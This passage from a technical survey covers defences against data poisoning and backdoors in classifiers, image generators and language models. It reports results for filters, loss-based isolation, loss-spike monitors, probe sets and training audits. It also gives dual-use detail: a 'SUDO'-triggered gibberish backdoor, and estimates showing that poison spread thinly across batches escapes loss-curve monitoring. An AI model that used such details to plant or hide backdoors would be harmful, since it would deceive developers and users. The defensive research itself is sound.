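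Finally, it refines the group of suspected samples. If many of them share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, it can replace the group with all the samples containing that phrase. Otherwise, it looks for a sharp drop in the measurements near the top of a ranking and may keep only the samples above the drop.

### TraceGuard's results

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 combinations of attack and training task. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones, and its recall never fell below 90%. Among the other filters, the one with the highest recall uses a model to check whether each image matches its text. It caught 46.9% of the poisoned samples and discarded 23.0% of the clean ones. A filter that scores each sample by how densely its neighbours are packed caught only 7.4%, so comparing samples works only if the comparison detects what the poisoned ones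 have in common.

The group also trained models on the filtered data. The attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases, and at most 10% in 17. These five cases show how much the results varied:

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean samples removed | Attack success, before and after | Change in ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 10.0% | 100% → 0% | −1.3 points |
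| MP-Nav | 100% | 4.5% | 94.3% → 0.7% | −14.2 points |
| BadCLIP++ | 100% | 4.7% | 91.4% → 3.2% | −2.4 points |
| TokenSwap | 92.1% | 7.9% | 82.5% → 39.2% | −9.7 points |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 91.3% | 4.1% | 93.1% → 94.0% | −1.2 points |

The last row shows high recall giving no protection. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard had found left a few behind, and the attack still worked 79% of the time. Removing all the poisoned samples reduced its success rate to under 2%.

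TraceGuard also missed the poison in BadCLIP++ at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. In a collection of 100,000 samples, 5% is 5,000, so an attacker could evade the filter by poisoning fewer than that. A company also cannot use the filter to check whether its data are clean, because on collections with no poison it still removed 5% to 10% of the samples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several.

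An attacker who adapted to TraceGuard had mixed success. With BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the wording cut TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but the attack then worked only 8% of the time even without a defence, down from 87%. This fits the theory that poison has to lose some of its effect to avoid detection. In another attack, using only two alternative wordings cut recall to 12.7%, and the attack still worked 16.5% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% without the rewording. TraceGuard's results also depended on which encoder it used, and it found only part of the poison when there were several attacks at once.

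These are the developers' own results, and all the models they trained either match images with text or write text about images. They did not test an image generator or either of the other attacks in this section. Associative poisoning can work on images that have no text. Silent Branding doesn't change the captions and alters only a small part of each picture, so most of TraceGuard's measurements would probably barely change.

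## Watching each sample's loss and gradient during training

TraceGuard checks samples for signs of a combined effect without training a model on them. A defender who trains the model can measure each sample's effect more directly by recording its loss and gradient during training. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where some kinds of poisoned samples have unusually low losses and others have unusually high ones.

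### Backdoors that the network learns too quickly

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks in turn and plotted the average loss of the clean and backdoored images separately. The loss always fell much faster on the backdoored images, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). The network learns these images faster because the trigger always comes with the same label, which gives it a shortcut, while clean images of a class such as birds vary.

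Deleting the images with the lowest loss is not enough. The plots show averages, and some backdoored images still had high losses. At least two of the attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 backdoored images, so they could still work if the filter missed that many. If the defender waits longer than about 20 epochs to filter, many clean images have low losses too.

Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap before it uses it:

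1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train with a modified loss. If $\ell$ is a sample's ordinary loss, the network minimises $\mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell\,]$, with $\gamma = 0.5$.
2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. For the other 80 epochs, minimise the average loss on the remaining samples minus the average loss on the isolated ones.

In the first step, training lowers a sample's loss as usual if it is above 0.5, but flips the sign and pushes the loss back up if it is below. The classifier's loss is cross-entropy, as in a language model, so a loss of 0.5 means a probability of about 61% for the assigned label. The loss on clean images tends to stay around 0.5, while the loss on many backdoored ones drops well below it because the network learns them so fast. The third step trains the network to get the isolated images wrong. This weakens the link between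 the trigger and its label, even for backdoored images that the second step missed.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 98% of the time without the defence and 8% with it. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 84% without the defence and 85% with it. On unpoisoned data, the defence reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The comparison slightly overstates the defence's effect, because Li and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped images only when training the defended networks, and such changes can weaken a trigger by themselves.

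Triggers that varied or blended into the picture were harder to remove. One attack that gives each image a different trigger still worked 18% of the time on CIFAR-10. Another, which lays a second picture faintly over the whole image, worked 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on traffic signs. The highest success rate on CIFAR-10 was 30%, for the Composite Backdoor attack.

Even with half the data poisoned, isolating 1% of the samples reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, two of the four attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

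*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, also found that networks usually learn poisoned samples faster, especially when the poison is strong or plentiful. But in some tests of BadNets, the original patch attack, the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones, probably because random cropping had cut off the small patch. Later defences have tried signals other than loss. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes one that amplifies an image's pixel values and checks whether the network's answer stays the same.

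Li and colleagues argue that fast learning is a basic weakness of backdoors, because an attacker who makes the trigger harder to learn will need to poison more samples. Two of the attacks they tested support this, since both slowed the fall in loss but the defence still reduced their success rates to below 0.1%. However, all ten attacks tested were older than the defence, so none was an adaptive attack designed to evade it.

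### Poison that keeps a high loss

The network learns other poisoned samples slowly. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" conflicts with the clean pictures of both animals, so the network gets it wrong until it memorises that picture. The high-loss filter that Shan and colleagues tried against Nightshade relies on this kind of conflict.

These invented losses show how four images might behave in a classifier with ten classes. A network that guesses at random has a loss of about 2.3.

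| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and easy | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Clean and rare | 2.30 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Backdoored | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mislabelled | 2.50 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 0.15 |

At epoch 5, a rule that discards every image with a loss below 0.1 removes the backdoored image but not the mislabelled one. Discarding images with a loss above 1.5 instead removes the mislabelled image and the rare clean one, but leaves the backdoored one. By epoch 20, the first rule also removes the easy clean image. By epoch 100, the network has memorised every image, and the losses are of little use for telling them apart.

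Using both rules at epoch 5, with the upper limit raised to 2.5, would work for these four images, but losses in real datasets overlap much more. Some clean images are so easy that the network learns them almost at once, and some are stranger than the mislabelled ones. If a backdoor uses many different triggers, the loss on its samples might also follow the same path as the loss on an ordinary clean image, and neither rule would detect them.

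### Samples isolated in gradient space

The loss measures how wrong the network is about a sample, but not how the sample will change the network. Two samples with the same loss can push the parameters in different directions. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) used this difference in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* to defend against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular image.

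The attacker makes faint changes to a set $P$ of correctly labelled images, so that their average gradient imitates the gradient that the target image would have with the wrong label:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} g_i \approx g_{\text{target}}$$

Training on the poisoned images pushes the network towards the wrong answer for the target. The poisoned images that mattered most did not have especially high losses, and dropping high-loss images mainly removed clean ones.

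Faint changes can't bring every poisoned image's gradient close to the target's. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, about 8% were enough for the attack to succeed. During training, the gradients of these effective images moved away from those of their own class. Most ended up isolated rather than clustered together, because each image had started from a different picture.

The defence, called EPIC, looks for this isolation:

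1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representatives, called medoids, whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the other samples. Together they make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every sample to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop each medoid that represents only itself.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

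Suppose the gradients of four samples are single numbers, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and the defender chooses two medoids. The best choice is 1.1 and 5.0. The medoid 1.1 represents three samples, but 5.0 represents only itself, so EPIC drops the 5.0 sample. Real gradients have millions of components, so EPIC uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer, which takes little more computation than the loss.

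Yang and colleagues tried the method on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each aimed at a different target image:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 2 h 33 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

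EPIC is fast partly because the network no longer trains on the samples EPIC drops. The lost accuracy suggests many of those samples were useful. Like the high-loss filter, EPIC probably discards rare clean images, because they too have few neighbours.

EPIC also reduced the success of a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger from 79% to 12%, but lowered accuracy by six points. It may do worse against simpler backdoors. If hundreds of images share the same patch and the same wrong label, their gradients are likely to be similar, and EPIC keeps samples that have close neighbours. TraceGuard assumes the opposite, that poisoned samples reinforce one another. Yang and colleagues recognise that an adaptive attacker would try to make clusters of effective poison. They expect this to take a lot of resources, but leave one version, in which the attacker carefully chooses the starting images, for future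 work.

### Influence functions

A defender who has already seen a model misbehave may want to know which training samples caused it. Retraining without each sample in turn would be too slow for a large model, so an influence function estimates the answer from gradients:

$$I(z_{\text{test}}, z_k) = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_k)$$

Here $\nabla L(z_k)$ is the gradient of the loss on training sample $z_k$, and $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ is the gradient of the loss on the output under investigation. $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. The formula estimates how fast the loss on that output would change if the training sample had slightly more weight in training.

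For a model with one parameter, suppose the two gradients are −3 and −4 and the curvature is 2. The influence is $-(-3) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-4) = -6$. The negative sign means the training sample made the test output more likely. Removing it from a set of 1,000 samples would raise the loss on that output by about $6/1{,}000 = 0.006$.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, or fine-tune only a small number of added parameters. *TuCo* (2025) notes that researchers have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but that the method does not directly extend to models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

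The approximations may not be good enough to find poisoned samples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on instructions containing triggers such as "sudo mode". They then gave each method a triggered prompt and checked whether its top-ranked training sample had the same trigger. Two of the methods approximated the Hessian and a third left it out. For comparison, they also ranked training samples by how similar the model's internal representation of each sample was to its representation of the prompt.

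| Different triggers in the data | Influence methods correct | Representation similarity correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–82% | 100% |
| 3 | 31–52% | 100% |
| 5 | 16–43% | 96–100% |

In another test, 20 harmful samples made up 8% of the fine-tuning data. The influence methods ranked a harmful sample first at most 21% of the time, compared with at least 96% for representation similarity. But the 20 samples that representation similarity ranked highest included only 51% of the harmful ones for one model and 16% for the other.

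One explanation is that the formula measures changes in parameters, which may not predict behaviour well. Fine-tuning one model on harmful data moved its parameters about as far as fine-tuning it on harmless data. But the harmful data raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 91 percentage points, while the harmless data raised it by less than one.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) is more favourable to influence functions, and cites work in which they did better than similarity methods. It uses them to identify training examples that make a language model toxic, then penalises those examples during training. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test its approximation, EK-FAC, which may explain some of the disagreement. In either case, the defender has to supply an example of the bad behaviour, which is a serious limitation when a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

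*GradSentry*, the filter for fine-tuning data described earlier, needs neither a Hessian nor a known bad output. It calculates one gradient per sample before fine-tuning begins, in 20 to 50 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. With 10% of the data poisoned, it caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of data set and attack. But on one of the four data sets, judging by its F1 scores, 42% to 46% of the samples it removed were clean.

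GradSentry's developers also tried an adaptive attack that added bland sentences to the question and put part of the correct answer before the malicious text. Recall stayed at 100%. But this attack, like every attack in the main tests, made the model produce the same sentence with a malicious link. GradSentry's signal was clearest in the layer that determines the output words, so an attack with varied outputs might be harder to detect.

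### When poison acts on a personalised image generator

Textual inversion teaches an existing image generator about a new object from a few photographs. It adds one word to the generator's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents that word. To stop others from using their pictures this way, people can add a faint perturbation that spoils the result. Every training image may then be poisoned, leaving no clean majority to compare a suspect image with.

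In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied six such perturbations. Two raise the generator's loss on the picture and two lower it, so a filter that flagged only high losses or only low losses would miss some of them.

The researchers located the effect by replacing the new word's embedding with those of random other words and mapping where in the picture the generator's noise prediction changed. The map highlighted the object after training on clean photographs, but after training on poisoned ones it was noisy and spread far into the background, particularly at low and middle noise levels (roughly the first 600 of 1,000 steps).

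They also measured the loss on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images at 21 noise levels. One of the loss-raising perturbations increased the loss at the lower and middle levels, but not at step 0 or at high levels.

The way diffusion models learn explains this pattern. At step 0 the picture contains no noise, so the network cannot infer the noise it must predict, and its best prediction is zero whatever the picture shows. Near step 1,000 the input is almost pure noise, and the network can return that input as its prediction. The new word makes little difference in either case, so most learning happens at the steps in between. Most of these attacks design their perturbations with the same kind of loss, so the perturbations also act mainly at those steps.

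The group's changed training procedure, Safe-Zone Training, has three parts:

1. Compress the photographs heavily as JPEGs, which weakens the perturbation.
2. Train only at steps 500 to 1,000, where the poison has less effect.
3. Count the loss only on the object and a narrow margin around it.

With a mask $M$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon) \odot M\|^2, \qquad t \ge 500$$

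where $z_t$ is the noisy compressed image, $c$ is the prompt with the new word, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids point by point.

The group tested the procedure on a public photo collection made for studying personalisation. The scores below measure how closely the generated pictures resemble the clean photographs, and higher is better. The column for high noise levels alone uses steps 600 to 1,000.

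| Training photographs | Normal training | High noise levels only | JPEG only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Poison that raises the loss (ADM+) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Poison that lowers the loss (ADM−) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Average of six poisons | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

On average, the full procedure recovered the quality of normal training on clean photographs. Avoiding the low noise levels contributed little by itself, because it helped against poison that raises the loss but hurt against poison that lowers it. JPEG compression and the mask together scored 0.45 without this noise restriction. The restriction is more useful without a mask, since combining it with JPEG compression scored 0.43. Stopping training early didn't help, because the poison was almost as damaging after 1,000 training steps as after 10,000.

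None of the six perturbations was designed to defeat this defence. An adaptive attacker could try to design one that acts at high noise levels and survives compression. The procedure would also be hard to apply to a generator trained from scratch. Textual inversion can skip the low noise levels because the generator can already produce fine detail, but a new generator must be trained at those levels too. Someone would also have to decide which part of each web image matters.

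### Why there are few tests on generative models

Few published tests follow individual samples through the training of a diffusion or language model. Recent defences for image generators tend to start from an already trained model. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reconstructs the trigger from a backdoored generator. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) models how an image normally forms as the generator removes noise, and flags prompts whose images form differently. It then replaces words in a flagged prompt to find the trigger.

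The computation required is probably one reason. A diffusion model's loss depends on random noise, so a fair comparison needs several measurements of each image. Repeating the 21 measurements on all 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic would take 12.6 billion runs of the network, and tracking the losses over time would multiply that number.

Loss trajectories are harder to obtain in language model pre-training, because developers often use each document only once or a few times. A document that the model reads once has a single loss. Developers could score every document with several saved copies of the model, but they would have to process the whole data set again for each copy. Recording the average loss of the whole run takes almost no extra computation, but a few hundred poisoned documents can easily go unnoticed in that average.

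## Watching the loss curve of a whole language-model run

Developers of large language models routinely record the average loss of every batch, because a training run can go wrong for many reasons besides poison. The most visible sign of trouble is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a curve that otherwise falls slowly. In published training records, developers mostly trace spikes to causes other than poison. If poison reliably caused spikes, the loss curve would alert developers to it without any extra monitoring.

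### Spikes without an attacker

*COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that the company described in 2022. After each spike, they returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had set it off. *ZClip* (2025) reports that they skipped several hundred batches each time. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), the same batches caused no spike when the engineers trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data caused spikes only when the model was in a particular state.

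*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes a 300-billion-parameter model, similarly attributes loss spikes to interactions between the data and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. When a spike occurs, the training program skips the update and mixes the same samples into later batches. This is sensible if the samples are harmless, but it would also give a poisoned document another chance to affect the model.

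In experiments on smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that triggered a spike only postponed the next one. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

The optimizer can also cause loss spikes, regardless of what the data contain. Adam, a widely used optimizer, sets the size of its steps from a running average of recent squared gradients. If the gradients suddenly grow, the average lags behind and the steps are too large for a while. *COPUS* reports spikes of this kind after increases in batch size. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that giving recent gradients more weight in the average reduced the number of spikes in a 187-million-parameter model.

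Rounding errors can also make a run fail. Chen and colleagues describe runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. Their small models failed this way when the output layer calculated with 16-bit numbers, but stayed stable with 32-bit numbers. The researchers provoked the failures with unusually high learning rates, so large commercial runs may behave differently.

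Bad data can cause spikes too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports removing text that repeats the same short sequence many times, because it can lead to spikes. An attacker might use such text to disrupt a run, though a simple filter would catch it. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports a whole pre-training run without spikes and credits the network's design and starting parameters, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the data are clean.

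### Automatic alarms

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of spikes in six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters. During its training, a program checked the recent losses every 30 minutes and restarted the run if both of these conditions held:

- the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row;
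- the highest loss in those ten steps was above 1.2.

The normal loss was about 0.9. The first condition excludes isolated noisy steps, and the second excludes mild rises that don't get worse. The team had used the same kind of test for an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, described in *K2-V2* (2025).

Fixed thresholds fail when the normal loss changes. Partway through training, the team switched to a new mixture of data and restarted the optimizer. The average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and was still 0.98 at the end of pre-training, although nothing was wrong.

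To compare spikes across models, the team used a measure that adapts to the curve. If $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $m_t$ is the median of recent losses and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of those losses from their own running median, then

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

The score $z_t$ is roughly how many typical fluctuations the loss is above its recent level. The team counted a spike whenever $z_t$ rose above 5.

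By this measure, the largest model had 376 spikes, 222 of them on stretches of training that the team later discarded. Most were short, and half of those in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. In one of the longer ones, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back about 2,500 steps and trained through the same stretch again without trouble.

In another recurring spike, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. After the team resumed from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within a few steps. A run from step 196,000 passed the same point smoothly, so a bad batch alone doesn't seem to explain the spikes. As with PaLM, the state of the model seems to have mattered at least as much as the data.

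Gradient size gives little extra warning of a loss spike. *SPAM* (2025) found that gradient spikes typically came before loss spikes in models with 60 to 70 million parameters, and the OLMo 2 developers often saw the same. But in the largest K2-Horizon model, gradient growth predicted a loss spike only in the ten steps before it, and the team suspects the growth may already be part of the spike.

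An engineer who treated every spike as possible poisoning would have had 376 cases to investigate in this one run, and most or all would probably have been false alarms. Investigating them would be worth the effort only if real poison also caused spikes.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes mentioned in the first section, tested how much poisoned data a backdoor needs as models grow. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

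The group trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, three with 250 and three with 500, making 72 models.

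Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly picked tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

To measure whether the attack succeeded, the group had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The group counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

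With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in a second experiment, where the group continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The same was true when they fine-tuned chat models to obey harmful requests, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

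Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a commercial model. They chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, because it is easy to measure during pre-training. They leave open whether a more complex one, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, would need more poisoned documents. In their limited test, the pre-training backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though the researchers cite work in which larger models kept backdoors added in other ways. Continued training on clean text also weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly.

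The finding may not extend to the largest models either. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on nearly 60 times as many.

### How far poison can move the average

The effect of poison on the average loss is easy to estimate. If poisoned tokens make up a share $p$ of the data and each has a loss $\Delta$ higher than an ordinary token, the average rises by

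$$p\,\Delta$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000, or about 0.00016% of the run's 260 billion tokens. If the loss on each poisoned token is 5 units higher, the average loss rises by 0.000008.

For comparison, *K2-Horizon* describes a jump from 0.89 to 1.07 as about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which was therefore about 0.012. Each batch in that run held about 34 million tokens. The last three rows of the table use these figures.

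| Poison, at 5 extra units of loss per token | Rise in the average | Compared with the usual fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents spread over the 13-billion-parameter run | 0.000008 | 1/1,500 |
| One document in one batch | 0.00025 | 1/48 |
| All 250 documents in one batch | 0.063 | 5 times |
| 1% of the tokens in every batch | 0.05 | 4 times |

The assumed increase of five units in loss may be too low for gibberish. A model that assigns equal probability to 250,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.4 on each, so the loss on random tokens could be 10 units higher than on ordinary text. This would double every rise in the table, but the first two would still be far too small to notice.

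Averaging over many steps does not solve the problem. The first phase of the K2-Horizon run lasted 210,000 steps. If the fluctuations at different steps are independent, their average over that phase would still vary by about 0.000026, three times the rise in the first row. The developer would also need an otherwise identical run on clean data for comparison.

Putting all 250 documents in one batch might cause a loss spike just large enough to count, but it would last a single step, and the K2 Team's monitor restarts a run only after ten bad steps. Spreading the documents out makes them both harder to see and more effective. In the language-switching experiment, it took more poisoned samples in total to create the backdoor when each batch had a higher share of them, perhaps because the model got fewer separate updates from them.

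Poison in 1% of every batch would raise the loss curve noticeably if it began partway through training. If it was there from the start, the developer would see a normal-looking but slightly high curve. Such an attack would also require about 150 billion poisoned tokens in a run the size of K2-Horizon's largest.

These estimates assume that poison is hard to predict, which is often false. The loss on a fluent false statement may be barely higher than on a true one. Text that always gives the same response to a trigger becomes easier to predict than clean text once the model has learned it, much like the backdoored images in the previous section, and would then slightly lower the average loss.

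The average loss curve can reveal a sudden influx of garbage text, a fault in the program that supplies the data, or a large change in the data mixture. It is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents, a modest number of fluent falsehoods, or altered relations between facts that leave the text just as easy to predict.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran many pre-training experiments within a single run of a 1-billion-parameter model. The loss curve closely followed that of the original model and had no significant spikes, although the paper did not test whether poison could be detected.

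### Separate curves and probe sets

A developer can make monitoring more sensitive by plotting a separate loss curve for each source of data, such as books, code or court opinions. The training program already calculates a loss for every token, so it only has to record where each token came from. Separate curves would also show whether a rise in the average came from a change in the mixture of sources or from a change within one source.

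The gain depends on the size of the source. Suppose a source supplies a share $s$ of each batch and all the poison comes through it. The poison then raises that source's curve by $1/s$ times as much as it raises the overall curve. But the source's curve averages fewer tokens, so its random fluctuations grow as well, by about $1/\sqrt{s}$. The poison therefore stands out better by a factor of

$$\frac{1/s}{1/\sqrt{s}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}$$

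For a source that supplies 1% of the tokens, this is a tenfold improvement. The effect of one poisoned document in a batch would grow from 1/48 of the usual fluctuation to about 1/5, which is still too small to see. There is almost no improvement for web text, which is where outsiders can most easily plant documents. English web pages made up about 57% of the pre-training data in *K2-V2*, which gives a factor of only 1.3. The developer could divide the web by site or by date, but each division makes the curves noisier, and the limiting case is the loss of each individual document.

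Developers can also keep a fixed set of trusted texts and questions, called a probe set, out of the training data and test every checkpoint on it. Because the probes never change, differences between batches do not affect the result. A hospital's developer, for example, could include questions about drug doses and look for the checkpoint at which the answers got worse. The developer would then start by inspecting the data used just before that checkpoint.

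A probe set can detect only what it covers, so one without the trigger is unlikely to expose a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. They found that inputs resembling the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor soon after the poisoning, but this effect faded quickly with more clean training. A defender who does not know the trigger would also have trouble writing such inputs.

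Probe scores also change for harmless reasons. The 70-billion-parameter K2 model's scores on a set of school mathematics problems were unstable in a later stage of training. The K2 Team attributes this partly to the data used at each stage and partly to changes in how the model laid out its answers, which the scoring program misread. A falling score is a reason to investigate, but not proof that somebody poisoned the data.

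Outsiders can run probes too if the developer publishes its checkpoints. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints from its six K2-Horizon models, along with the training data and logs, so a researcher who later discovers a trigger could work out roughly when a model learned it. Few developers of commercial models allow this.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Loss curves and probes assume that the people running the training report it honestly. An insider could filter the data as agreed, then train on something else. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a way to catch this, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. An independent auditor repeats individual steps of the training and checks that the results match:

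1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint, with parameters $W_t$.
2. The trainer performs one step. The trainer then gives the auditor the new parameters and the full recipe, including the batch of data, the optimizer settings and the random seeds.
3. The auditor repeats the step from $W_t$, but updates only the last layer or last few layers.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers, and rejects the step if it is too large.

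If $W^{\text{trainer}}$ and $W^{\text{auditor}}$ are the two versions of the last layers, the auditor accepts the step when

$$\|W^{\text{auditor}} - W^{\text{trainer}}\| < \epsilon$$

The auditor sets the limit $\epsilon$ by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary.

An auditor can check a single training step by updating only the last layers, because every gradient in that step is calculated from the same starting parameters, so leaving the earlier layers unchanged does not affect how the last layers should change. After several steps it does, because the trainer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not. The method did become less reliable when the auditor checked longer sequences of steps at once.

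Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time needed to run it, so auditing every step would add at least a third to the computation. The auditor could instead check a random selection of steps.

Seddik and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning four small language models. The trainer claimed to have used clean data but had put a backdoor trigger in part of the batch. One backdoor made the model refuse legitimate requests, with these results:

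| Model | Backdoor success with 10% of the batch poisoned | Poisoned share at which the last layer clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 56% | 50% |
| Falcon 3, 1 billion | 43% | about 10% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 25% | about 10% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16% | about 10% |

The model that was easiest to poison was also the hardest to audit from its last layer alone. Including a few earlier layers made the change visible at lower shares of poisoned data. The auditor also caught a trainer who reported one step but performed up to three more. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as with one poisoned step.

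These tests were very different from a large pre-training run. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest share of poison was 10% of a batch. A single poisoned document in one of K2-Horizon's batches would be about 0.005% of the batch's tokens. Swapping in one such document might change the last layer by less than the normal variation between honest runs. The trainer and auditor also need identical hardware, because different machines round numbers differently. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the last layer unchanged.

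Even a perfect version of this check would not detect poison in the data that the trainer declares. If the declared batch contains a poisoned document, the auditor trains on the same document, gets the same parameters and accepts the step. The check is still useful against an insider who changes the data after filtering. For this, the company would have to record a cryptographic hash of the filtered data, so that the auditor could confirm that each declared batch came from it.

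## Screening the data used to fine-tune a language model or image generator

Few companies train a large model from scratch, so most will encounter poisoned data when they fine-tune somebody else's model. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) note in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning sets often contain only thousands of examples. One person spending a minute on each example could read 5,000 in about two working weeks, whereas pre-training sets are too large to read this way.

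A small set also gives each poisoned example more weight. One example in a set of 5,000 is 0.02% of the data, more than 100 times the combined share of the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model described above.

Good examples are expensive to write, so companies often collect them from outsiders. Some accept conversations that users submit, and others run a chatbot and keep what people type into it. In both cases, an attacker may need only a user account to add poisoned examples.

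### Anomaly detectors and language-model judges

Furukawa and Oprea tested whether automatic filters could find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. The poison was meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. It consisted only of ordinary mathematics, with no nonsense or harmful text.

Three of the filters were text anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a few vectors that describe normal text and flags text that they describe poorly. DATE trains a network on tasks made from the texts, and SIK converts each text's representation into a list of numbers that are mostly zero, then scores it. The researchers ran each detector on the instructions alone, on the responses alone and on both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples.

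The fourth filter was a language-model judge, which read each example and decided whether to keep it. It was prompted to remove any example that did not serve the task of solving problems, did not address the request, was unsafe, exposed private information or contained an attempt to get round safeguards.

These are the shares of poison that the filters caught:

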